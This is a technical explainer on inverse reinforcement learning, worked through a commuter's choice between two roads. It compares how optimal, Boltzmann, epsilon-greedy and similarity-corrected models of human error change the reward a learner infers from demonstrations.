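# Models of Suboptimal Human Demonstrators in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

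## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number attached to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm starts with a person's behaviour, such as driving a car, flying a helicopter or choosing between job offers, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had studied nearly the same problem for more than a decade under the name dynamic discrete choice.

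IRL is attractive mainly because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp an object safely and a language model that should stay polite. An agent can score well on almost any hand-written reward for these tasks in some way the programmer didn't intend. With IRL, people can demonstrate the task instead. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

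Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but people don't act optimally. An algorithm that learns from real people therefore needs an assumption about how their behaviour departs from the optimum, and different assumptions lead it to infer different rewards from the same behaviour.

### One driver, two roads

IRL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. Take a driver who goes from home to work each morning and can use either a motorway or a river road. The description has these parts:

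- A state s is a situation the driver can be in: at home, on a clear motorway, in a motorway jam, on the river road, at work.
- An action a is something the driver can do in a state. At home, the driver can turn for the motorway or for the river road.
- The transitions give the probability of each next state s′. Turning for the motorway leads to clear traffic with probability 0.8 and to a jam with probability 0.2. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
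- The reward r(s, a, s′) is a number for each transition. Here it is minus the minutes spent: 5 to reach either road, then 10 on a clear motorway, 30 in a jam or 20 by the river. At work the driver stays put and gets zero at every later step.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts. Here it is 0.9.
- A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

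The return of a trip is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards. For the two turns at home:

Q(home, motorway) = −5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30)) = −17.6

Q(home, river road) = −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23

An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value, so under this reward the driver should always take the motorway. On one morning in five, the driver will get stuck in a jam and arrive later than by the river road. The late arrival is bad luck rather than a mistake, because the Q-value already averages over the traffic.

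### Running the calculation backwards

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner (the algorithm) is given the states, the actions, the transitions and usually the discount factor, along with a record of which action the demonstrator took in which state. It has to infer the reward from these.

To do that it needs a demonstrator model: a rule f that takes a reward and returns the policy that a person with that reward would follow. (The demonstrator is whoever produces the record, here the driver. Much of the literature says "behavioural model".) The learner then inverts the rule, looking for a reward r̂ such that f(r̂) matches the observed policy. In the Bayesian version, which Steinhardt and Evans set out in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, the learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and updates it by how well that reward predicts the recorded actions:

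P(r | record) ∝ P(r) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, r)

The demonstrator model, f, supplies the last factor. If the driver actually turns rewards into actions by a different rule g, the learner solves f(r̂) = g(r), and the inferred reward r̂ need not equal the true reward r. This mismatch between f and g is called misspecification.

How much an error in the inferred reward r̂ matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two purposes. One is to copy a skill. A robot that should park like an expert needs a reward that leads to expert parking, whether or not the expert cared about what that reward measures. Errors tend to cancel in this case, because a learner that uses the same behavioural model f to infer the reward and then to generate behaviour reproduces the behaviour it observed.

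The other purpose is to learn what a person wants, usually so that a machine can help them get more of it. Errors in r̂ do not cancel out in this case. The machine looks for the best policy under r̂, which may differ from anything the person did. If r̂ includes the person's mistakes as preferences, the machine will pursue those mistakes, perhaps more competently than the person made them. Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that this makes the model of human error central to the problem. A perfect predictor of a person yields only an imitation of that person. To do better, a machine has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and only the error model contains that information. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for getting a car from A to B but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

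Somebody who only wants to copy driving may still prefer a reward to a list of recorded turns, because the reward should carry over to roads that nobody has demonstrated. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining the appeal of IRL. To carry over, the reward has to be correct for the new roads as well as the recorded ones.

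### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if the driver is perfect and the record is endless, the learner can't uniquely determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note this and credit the observation to Russell in 1998.

A reward that is zero everywhere fits any record of behaviour, because it gives every policy a return of zero and so makes every policy optimal. The same is true of any constant reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that a solver that checks only for consistency with the record may well output one of these rewards.

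Other changes keep all the information about which action is best and still can't show up in an optimal driver's choices. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays best. Adding a constant c to every reward, including the zeros at work, adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. And then there is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace r by

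r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any trip the added terms cancel in pairs. What the driver gains on entering a state, the driver pays back on leaving it, and only −Φ of the starting state survives. Every Q-value in state s therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the comparison between actions in that state doesn't change. (Adding a constant turns out to be a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.)

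If Φ is 20 on the river road and 0 elsewhere in the driver example, the reward for turning onto the river road becomes −5 + 0.9 × 20 = 13, and the reward for driving along it falls from −20 to −40. The Q-value of the turn is still 13 + 0.9 × (−40) = −23, although a person reading this table would think that the driver loves turning onto the river road and hates driving along it.

As long as the roads stay the same, this is harmless. But if roadworks divert everyone who turns for the river road into the motorway jam, the turn is worth −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32 under the true reward, far worse than the motorway's −17.6. A learner that stored the shaped reward by state and action would still give the turn a reward of 13, calculate its value as 13 + 0.9 × (−30) = −14, and send the driver into the jam. Storing a separate reward for each next state would avoid the error only if the learner had the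 right reward for turning towards the river and landing in a jam, and the record holds no evidence about that because it had never happened. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for the standard demonstrator models, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learner got its data but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one.

More varied data or further assumptions can narrow the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues study demonstrators whose choices are random in a particular way, and show that the record can identify the reward if it covers behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Economists more often assume the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of John Rust's study of bus-engine replacement, where the model takes the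 payoff of installing a new engine as given and infers the rest. Rust himself, writing with Rawat, calls the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Kim and colleagues instead leave the ambiguity in place and work with the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards consistent with the record and the assumptions.

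Imperfect behaviour can reveal more about a reward than perfect behaviour. A perfect driver's choices show which turn is best, but not by how much. If a driver makes worse errors less often, the frequency of each error is evidence of how bad it is. Kang reports that, for one standard model of this kind with a known amount of noise, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward is potential shaping. So the demonstrator model affects how much the learner can find out about the reward, as well as what it concludes.

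### When two rewards count as the same

Since the learner can't recover the exact reward, it needs some standard for "close enough". The literature has two main ones.

Two rewards meet the weaker standard of equivalence if they have the same optimal policies. Suppose the example had a third route, over a mountain pass, which takes 50 minutes after the first 5 and so has a Q-value of −5 + 0.9 × (−50) = −50. A second reward that swaps the penalties for the pass and the river road still makes the motorway optimal, so the two rewards are equivalent by this standard. The standard is very loose, because one can pick any value for each state and then choose rewards so that the best actions attain it exactly and every other action falls short by any chosen amount.

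The stricter standard requires two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. The swapped reward fails this, because it puts the pass above the river road. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three operations: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, the turn for the motorway could give a reward of −6 when traffic is clear and −1 when there is a jam, instead of −5 either way.

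The right standard for judging a learnt reward depends on the machine that will act on it. If the machine can find the optimal policy, the learnt reward only has to agree with the true reward about which policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate observe that in most complex environments the machine can't find it, and will have to choose among suboptimal policies. It then matters a good deal whether the learnt reward ranks those policies correctly.

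### One wrong turn

So far we have assumed that the driver never errs. Suppose instead that the driver takes the motorway on nineteen mornings, but on the twentieth is in the wrong lane and ends up on the river road, while the learner still assumes that the driver's behaviour is optimal.

Suppose first that the learner considers only rewards of −w per minute, where w is unknown but not negative. The Q-values are then −17.6w for the motorway and −23w for the river road. The nineteen mornings on the motorway are consistent with any w. The twentieth, on the river road, is consistent only with w = 0, because for every positive w the river road is strictly worse, and an optimal driver never takes a strictly worse action. In the Bayesian version, this single slip gives every positive w a posterior probability of exactly zero, which leaves only the reward that is zero everywhere.

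A more flexible learner does no better. If w is fixed at 1 and the reward includes an unknown bonus θ for driving along the river, the river road's Q-value becomes −23 + 0.9θ, which equals the motorway's −17.6 at θ = 6. The motorway mornings require θ to be at most 6, and the river morning requires it to be at least 6. The learner must therefore conclude that the driver values the view at exactly six minutes and is indifferent between the roads every morning. A route planner built on this reward would take the driver along rivers in other towns whenever the detour added less than six minutes. Even after a thousand motorway mornings and one slip, the learner would still infer that θ is 6.

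The assumption of optimal behaviour also fails when people make no slips. An optimal policy almost always picks one action per state, but real people in what looks like the same state pick different ones, so the model assigns probability zero to ordinary data. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy. Some errors come from false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew the opening hours, it has to infer that they wanted a walk.

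To keep the sensible reward, the learner needs some other explanation for the river-road morning. Four are in common use, and each gives a different reading of it:

- Under the Boltzmann model, people choose better actions more often but not always, and a mistake becomes rarer the more it costs, so the river road is an error of moderate size and moderate rarity.
- Under the epsilon-greedy model, people take the best action except for a fixed fraction of the time, when they act at random, so the slip carries no information about how bad the river road is.
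- A satisficing demonstrator accepts any option that is good enough, and for this driver 25 minutes was good enough.
- If rewards differ from person to person, each driver pursues a shared reward plus a term of their own, and this one may simply like the river.

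## Noise that shrinks as mistakes get costlier: the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model is the usual way to allow for mistakes in IRL, and psychologists and economists use it widely too. It assumes that a demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action available in s. Machine-learning researchers call this function a softmax, and economists call it a multinomial logit. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the demonstrator always takes the best action. A negative β describes someone who prefers bad actions to good ones.

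### What the frequency of a mistake reveals

If we divide the formula for one action by the formula for another, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms then gives

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal β times the difference in their Q-values. Choice frequencies therefore measure that difference, scaled by β.

The driver chose the motorway on nineteen mornings and the river road on one. The odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. The Q-values were −17.6 and −23, a difference of 5.4 minutes, so β is 2.94/5.4 = 0.545 per minute. The same β predicts how often the driver will make other mistakes. The mountain pass, with a Q-value of −50, is 32.4 minutes worse than the motorway. That is six times the river road's disadvantage, so the odds of choosing the motorway over the pass are 19⁶ to 1, or about 47 million to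 1.

Under the Boltzmann model, the number of motorway mornings affects the inferred reward, although it made no difference to a learner that assumed optimal behaviour. With β fixed at 0.5, the best-fitting bonus for the river is about −0.5 minutes after nineteen motorway mornings and one slip, and −9.4 minutes after a thousand and one slip. The assumed β matters just as much. With β fixed at 1, the original twenty mornings give a bonus of 2.7 minutes, which implies that the driver likes the river.

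The practical case for the model is strong. It gives every action a positive probability, so a single slip can't rule out every sensible reward. Mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward, which is roughly what one would expect of a person who is trying to do well. The formula also applies beyond demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses it for comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and turning the robot off. Someone who turns a robot off could have done nothing, so the learner treats the act as a noisy choice between the robot stopping where it is and the robot carrying on.

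### Careless or indifferent?

In the formula, β and Q appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no choice probability. If the driver's reward is −w per minute, the record determines only the product βw = 0.545. A careless driver who hates wasting time can therefore produce the same record as a careful driver who barely minds it, and more mornings at the same junction won't help us tell them apart.

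Researchers handle this by convention, either fixing the unit of reward, for example by counting one minute as 1, or setting β to 1 and inferring the product of β and the reward. Under the second convention, a careless person's inferred reward comes out small, as if the person cared less about everything. The sizes of two people's inferred rewards are therefore comparable only if both people are equally careful. Observing someone in a second setting helps separate β from the reward only if something stays the same across both settings. If we assume that the driver's reward is the same on tired mornings as on rested ones, the choice frequencies from both give the ratio of the two βs, but not the value of either.

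### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a Boltzmann-type model in 2008 without starting from a theory of human error. They asked which policy a learner should pick when many fit the data. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a full derivation of the later, "causal" version, which goes as follows:

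1. Describe each action in each state by a list of features x(s, a), such as minutes spent or metres driven beside a river. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·x(s, a), with unknown weights w. Add up the discounted features along each of the demonstrator's trips and take the average.
2. Consider only policies that produce the same average features. Because the reward is a weighted sum, any such policy earns the same expected return as the demonstrator under every possible w, including the true one.
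3. Many policies still qualify. Among them, choose the one with the highest causal entropy, E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], which measures how random the policy's choices are. This is the policy that commits to least beyond what the data require. It also has the smallest expected log loss, a standard penalty for bad predictions, if an adversary may pick the truth from everything that fits the data.
4. Solve this constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature. The solution has the softmax form, and the multipliers play the role of the reward weights w. No separate β appears, because the weights absorb it.
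5. Find the weights by repeated adjustment. Start from a guess, compute the policy it implies, compute the average features that this policy would produce, and move w in the direction of the observed features minus the predicted ones. Stop when the gap closes.

The gap in the last step is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the procedure finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the softmax policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

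For the driver, we can use negative discounted minutes as the only feature. The observed choices average 0.95 × 17.6 + 0.05 × 23 = 17.87 minutes. At w = 0 the policy picks each road half the time and averages 20.3 minutes. The driver evidently minds delay more than w = 0 implies, so we increase w. At w = 0.2 the policy takes the river road one morning in four and averages 18.97 minutes, which is still too high. At w = 0.545 the average is 17.87, so the search stops at the same value the log-odds gave.

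The causal version can differ from the 2008 version only when actions have uncertain outcomes. The 2008 version maximised the entropy of whole trips, which includes the randomness of the traffic. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the assumed demonstrator seek risk. Suppose the motorway jams on half of all mornings instead of a fifth. Its Q-value is then −23, the same as the river road's, so the causal version predicts an even split. We can extend the 2008 version to this case by weighting each trip by its probability times the exponential of its return. The clear mornings then dominate the sum, and with w = 0.545 the 2008 version predicts the motorway at about 68 to 1, as if the driver could choose to have clear traffic.

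The method has worked well on real drivers. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers and used it to predict turns, routes and destinations. Rawat and Rust report that maximum entropy IRL correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out taxi routes in Pittsburgh. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with neural networks. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching argument then no longer applies, although the method still seems to work. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum entropy principle to large populations of interacting agents, on the grounds that it gives "the least biased explanation of the data".

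### Which Q-value goes into the formula

A Q-value depends on what the demonstrator will do afterwards, and researchers who all speak of a Boltzmann demonstrator make different assumptions about that. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the softmax formula as the likelihood in the Bayesian version of IRL, with the optimal Q-value, Q*, in the exponent:

P(record | r) = ∏ₜ exp(βQ*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ*(sₜ, a′))

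Maximum causal entropy IRL uses "soft" Q-values instead. Ordinary planning values a state by its best action. Soft planning replaces that maximum with a smoothed one:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses a self-consistent version of the Boltzmann model. This version computes Q-values assuming that the demonstrator will keep making Boltzmann choices, including mistakes.

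Imagine that a turn leads to a junction where one road to work takes 20 minutes and another takes 22, and let β be 0.545 as before. The value of arriving at the junction is then:

- −20 with optimal Q-values. The driver errs now, but values the future as if all later choices will be perfect.
- −20.5 with self-consistent Q-values, because the driver will take the slower road about one time in four.
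- −19.5 with soft Q-values, because the soft maximum adds a bonus for having more than one reasonable option.

Half a minute is not much, but the differences accumulate over a long trip with many junctions. A learner that uses the wrong version will attribute them to the roads. (In the original two-road example the driver makes only one decision, so all three versions give the same answer.)

Bayesian IRL shows how uncertain its answer is, while maximum entropy IRL gives a single best estimate. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had managed to run the Bayesian method only on fairly simple problems, whereas maximum entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots.

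### Three derivations of one formula

The oldest justification for modeling human errors with an exponential comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that Luce's choice rule gives each option a positive desirability v and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to v. The odds between two options then don't depend on which other options are available. Luce's rule alone doesn't connect desirability to reward, so the Boltzmann model adds the assumption that v is the exponential of the reward. A good reason to choose the exponential is that potential shaping shifts every Q-value in a state equally, and the odds stay the same under such a shift only if v is exponential (or constant, which would make every choice random).

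Other researchers start from limited effort. Cundy and Filan summarise a result by Ortega and Braun, who model a person as starting with some initial inclination p₀ towards each action and paying a cost to move away from it. The person chooses π to maximise

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/p₀(a))

The solution is π(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). If the person starts out indifferent, p₀ is the same for every action and the solution reduces to the Boltzmann model, where a higher β means that thinking takes less effort. A driver who has used the motorway for years doesn't start out indifferent, and a learner that ignores p₀ will wrongly infer a preference from the habit. Rawat and Rust describe a related result by Matějka and McKay, in which getting information about the options takes effort. They note that the result covers a single choice, and that a model of a sequence of choices would have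 to track what the person has learnt along the way.

Jeon and colleagues give a simpler argument about limited ability. Suppose we know only that the driver loses an average of 0.27 minutes per morning compared with always taking the motorway. Of all the distributions with this average loss, the Boltzmann model with β = 0.545 has the highest entropy. An average loss of 2.7 minutes corresponds to β = 0, and a larger loss to a negative β. This seems a good reason for an observer who knows only the average to use the formula, but it isn't evidence that people's errors are distributed this way.

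The third derivation comes from economics and assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Each time the driver reaches the junction, every action a has an extra reward u(a) that the driver sees and the observer doesn't, such as the chance to post a letter on the river road that morning. The driver picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + u(a), the best choice given everything the driver knows. If the extra rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale 1/β, the observer sees exactly the softmax frequencies. John Rust extended this result from single choices to sequences in 1987, building on work by Daniel McFadden.

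The Gumbel derivation also explains the soft Q-values. The soft maximum is the expected value of choosing after seeing the shocks, so two roads are worth more than one to a driver who can respond to the day's circumstances. Rawat and Rust find this explanation more natural than the usual one in IRL, that the demonstrator likes to randomise. But the Gumbel distribution was chosen in large part for convenience, because normally distributed shocks give no simple formula. The standard model also assumes that shocks are unrelated from one occasion to the next, which fails if the driver has a parcel to deliver by the river every day for a week.

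Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, also use Gumbel noise, but they interpret it as the demonstrator misjudging the reward through limited attention or faulty observation. The choice probabilities have the same form under either interpretation, so we can't tell from the record whether the driver went by the river that morning by mistake or to post a letter, though the answer matters for what would make the driver better off.

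### A separate β for each demonstrator

Some people are more careful than others. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that the parameter varies between demonstrators and criticise most Bayesian methods for treating it as known in advance. The obvious extension gives person i their own βᵢ and keeps the reward shared:

P(record | r, β₁, …, βₙ) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ exp(βᵢQ(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)) / Σₐ′ exp(βᵢQ(sᵢₜ, a′))

Jeon and colleagues use the same construction to combine different kinds of feedback, each with its own β.

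Suppose a second driver takes the river road on six mornings out of twenty. The log-odds are log(14/6) = 0.85, against 2.94 for the first driver. If the two share a reward, the second driver's β is about 29% of the first's. Only the ratio is known, so the scale problem remains, but the learner can now weight the evidence properly. It should infer much less from each choice by a person with a β near zero, because that person would often have made the same choice under a quite different reward. A learner that assumed the same β for both drivers would give the second driver's choices too much weight and the first's too little.

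A low β also affects predictions beyond one junction. The second driver should take the mountain pass about once for every 161 motorway trips, compared with once for every 47 million for the first. If the second driver never takes the pass, general carelessness is probably the wrong explanation. A personal liking for the river may be a better one, and a learner can estimate it jointly with β.

Separate βs make the fitting harder. Huo and colleagues point out that inferring β inside an IRL algorithm requires recomputing the optimal Q-values, which is impractical in large environments. One β per person may also be too few. Cundy and Filan's simulated planners use a higher β when carrying out practised routines than when choosing between routines.

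### When near-duplicates count as separate options

Under Luce's rule, the odds between any two options don't depend on the other options, so adding a copy of an option gives it a second share of the probability. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this in 1960. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Both routes are equally good, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right that hardly differ from the first, the model gives each of the four routes 0.25. The predicted chance of going left falls by half, although the left route is no less attractive than before. When Bobu and colleagues gave people a similar choice online, 41% went left, while the Boltzmann model predicted 23%.

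This distorts the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose the learner's map lists the two banks of the river as separate roads, although the driver thinks of them as one. If the driver takes the river route one morning in twenty, a learner using a β of 0.545 infers that each bank is 6.7 minutes worse than the motorway, instead of 5.4, because the map counts one option as two.

A robot arm can move along a continuum of paths, so near-duplicates are unavoidable. They can skew the predictions of maximum entropy IRL because, when outcomes are certain, it makes the probability of each whole trip proportional to the exponential of its return. Suppose one turn leads to a single road and another to a fork with two roads, and all three trips are equally good. Without discounting, maximum entropy IRL gives each trip a probability of one third, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will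 turn towards the fork. Bayesian IRL, which uses optimal Q-values, splits drivers evenly between the two turns and gives each road beyond the fork a quarter. Rawat and Rust consider this unequal treatment of equally good trips a bias in Bayesian IRL. That seems right if the roads beyond the fork are different, but if they are two lanes of the same road, the even split is the better prediction.

Bobu and colleagues propose to divide each path's weight by the number of similar paths:

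p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its total reward, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar the features of two paths are. Paths with identical features split the probability that one of them would get alone. The model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It predicted that 47.5% of people would go left in the choice where 41% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

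The correction changes how much a learner concludes from each demonstration. A learner using the Boltzmann model learns too much from paths with few close neighbours and too little from paths with many, because the model gives the latter a low probability even under the right reward. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that whichever model generated the data, inference was better when the learner assumed that model.

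LESS needs a measure of similarity, and the learner may not know which features make two paths seem alike to a person. Its results on a real robot arm were also mixed. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide the arm as it carried a mug, and checked whether the inferred reward stayed the same when they changed the sample of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the models learnt from one person at a time, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with up to 100 sampled paths, but not with 300. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann model's inference every time, which would make the inferred reward consistent but not necessarily correct.

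## Noise at a constant rate: the epsilon-greedy model

The epsilon-greedy model assumes that the chance of a mistake has nothing to do with its cost. In each state the demonstrator takes the best action, except that with a fixed probability ε, the slip rate, they pick an action at random. A random pick from n actions sometimes lands on the best one, so the choice probabilities are

π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/n, if a is the best action in s

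π(a | s) = ε/n, for every other action

The driver took the river road on one morning in twenty. With two roads, ε/2 = 0.05, so ε = 0.1. The driver acts at random on one morning in ten, and takes the motorway on half of those mornings. If the mountain pass opens as a third road and ε stays at 0.1, the model predicts the river road on one morning in thirty and the pass equally often, although the pass is six times as large a mistake. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds against the pass were 47 million to 1.

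### What the record can reveal

For a candidate reward r, let m be the number of recorded actions that are best under r, out of T recorded actions in all. If every state offers n actions and no two actions tie for best, then

P(record | r) = (1 − ε + ε/n)^m × (ε/n)^(T − m)

The reward enters this formula only through m, so the best-fitting reward is the one that makes the most recorded actions optimal. Each extra match multiplies the likelihood by 1 + n(1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for the driver. Assuming a different β in the Boltzmann model changed which reward fit best, but assuming a different slip rate here only changes how confident the learner is.

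Suppose again that the reward includes an unknown bonus θ for driving along the river. The motorway is the better road whenever θ is below 6, so every such θ matches the driver's choice on nineteen mornings, while every θ above 6 matches it on only one. The record is therefore 19¹⁸, or about 10²³, times more likely under the lower values. But the likelihood is the same for all the lower values. A bonus of 5.9 minutes and a penalty of 100 minutes fit equally well, and another thousand mornings at the same junction wouldn't separate them. A bonus of exactly 6, the only value open to a learner that assumed perfect behaviour, fits badly here. An indifferent driver would presumably split the mornings evenly, which makes the record about 20,000 times less likely than it is under any smaller value.

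Choice frequencies under this model therefore show which action is best in each state, but not by how much or how the other actions rank. For example, swapping the penalties for the river road and the pass leaves the likelihood unchanged. The learner can estimate the size of reward differences only by comparing states. If the driver usually accepts riverside detours of up to four minutes and usually refuses those of eight or more, the river must be worth between four and eight minutes to the driver. The choices of a driver who never made mistakes would give the same interval.

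The learner doesn't need to know much about the slips. Suppose the demonstrator's most common action in every state is the best one, and some candidate reward makes all of these actions optimal. Then, with enough data, the learner will identify the best action in every state, even if the slips aren't uniformly random.

### Errors that don't shrink with the stakes

The best argument for the model is that some errors don't become rarer as their consequences get worse. A driver who is lost in thought can miss a turn whether the wrong road adds five minutes or fifty to the trip, and a person can press the wrong button whether the result is minor or serious. Under the Boltzmann model, such a slip is almost impossible when the consequences are serious.

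*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes a constant error rate for people who compare behaviors rather than demonstrate them. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip they preferred. An algorithm then fitted a reward to their answers using a softmax over the total reward of each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random because, they argued, human raters have "a constant probability of making an error", which doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other.

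A random answer between two clips is right half the time, so assuming that 10% of answers are random implies an error rate of at least 5%. Christiano and colleagues list this assumption among several changes that helped in early experiments. They don't report measuring how often people make mistakes, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they don't explain how they chose 10%.

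Their model is a mixture of softmax choice and constant slips. For demonstrations, the same mixture is

π(a | s) = (1 − ε) × exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′)) + ε/n

Here is how often each model predicts the wrong choice between two actions, with β = 0.545 and ε = 0.1:

| Cost of the wrong action | Boltzmann | Epsilon-greedy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 25% | 5% | 28% |
| 5.4 minutes | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
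| 10.8 minutes | 0.3% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 32.4 minutes | 1 in 47 million | 5% | 5.0% |

In the mixture, error rates carry information about values when the options are close in value. Once the gap is wide enough, nearly all errors are slips, so the learner can't infer from them whether a mistake is bad or disastrous.

The mixture also limits the influence of any single choice. If the driver goes over the mountain pass once, a Boltzmann learner will change the reward a great deal to make the trip more probable. The mixture gives the same trip a probability of about one in thirty, so the learner can treat it as a slip and leave the reward unchanged.

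Different combinations of β and ε can explain the same choices. Taking the motorway on nineteen mornings out of twenty is consistent with β = 0.545 and no slips, with β = 0.67 and a slip rate of 0.05, or with a slip rate of 0.1 and otherwise perfect choices. To separate the two parameters, a learner needs choices with such large stakes that only slips could explain an error. Researchers can then estimate the slip rate instead of assuming it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a version of the formula in which the rate is fitted to the data.

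Others have used the mixture to simulate imperfect people. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, choose an answer by softmax, then flip it with probability ε. Their minimum error rate is ε, rather than ε/2 as with random answers, so slip rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) gives each simulated user a β between 0.1 and 10 and an ε between 0 and 0.2. These ranges produce overall error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. But overall error rates don't separate slips from other errors, so the match is weak evidence for any particular ε.

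Zheng, Liu and Ni brought a related idea to Bayesian IRL in 2014, with a method for "sparse behavior noise". Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) write in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that methods of this type can identify anomalous demonstrations only if most of the demonstrations come from an expert.

### Planning around one's own slips

An epsilon-greedy demonstrator, like a Boltzmann one, may or may not account for their own future mistakes when choosing actions, and their behavior can be very different in the two cases.

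The standard illustration is the cliff walk in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. A walker on a grid of four rows and twelve columns starts in the bottom left corner and wants to reach the bottom right. The ten squares in between are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 steps. A route one row further from the edge takes 15.

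Suppose the walker slips with ε = 0.1. With four directions, each step along the edge has a 1 in 40 chance of going over. Over ten such steps, the expected loss from falls is more than 25 points, compared with 2 points for the detour. A walker who allows for future slips therefore keeps away from the edge, while one who ignores them walks along it. Sutton and Barto use the example to compare two learning algorithms. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, learned the edge route. Sarsa, which estimates the value of its own slipping policy, learned a safer route and collected more reward during training because it fell less often.

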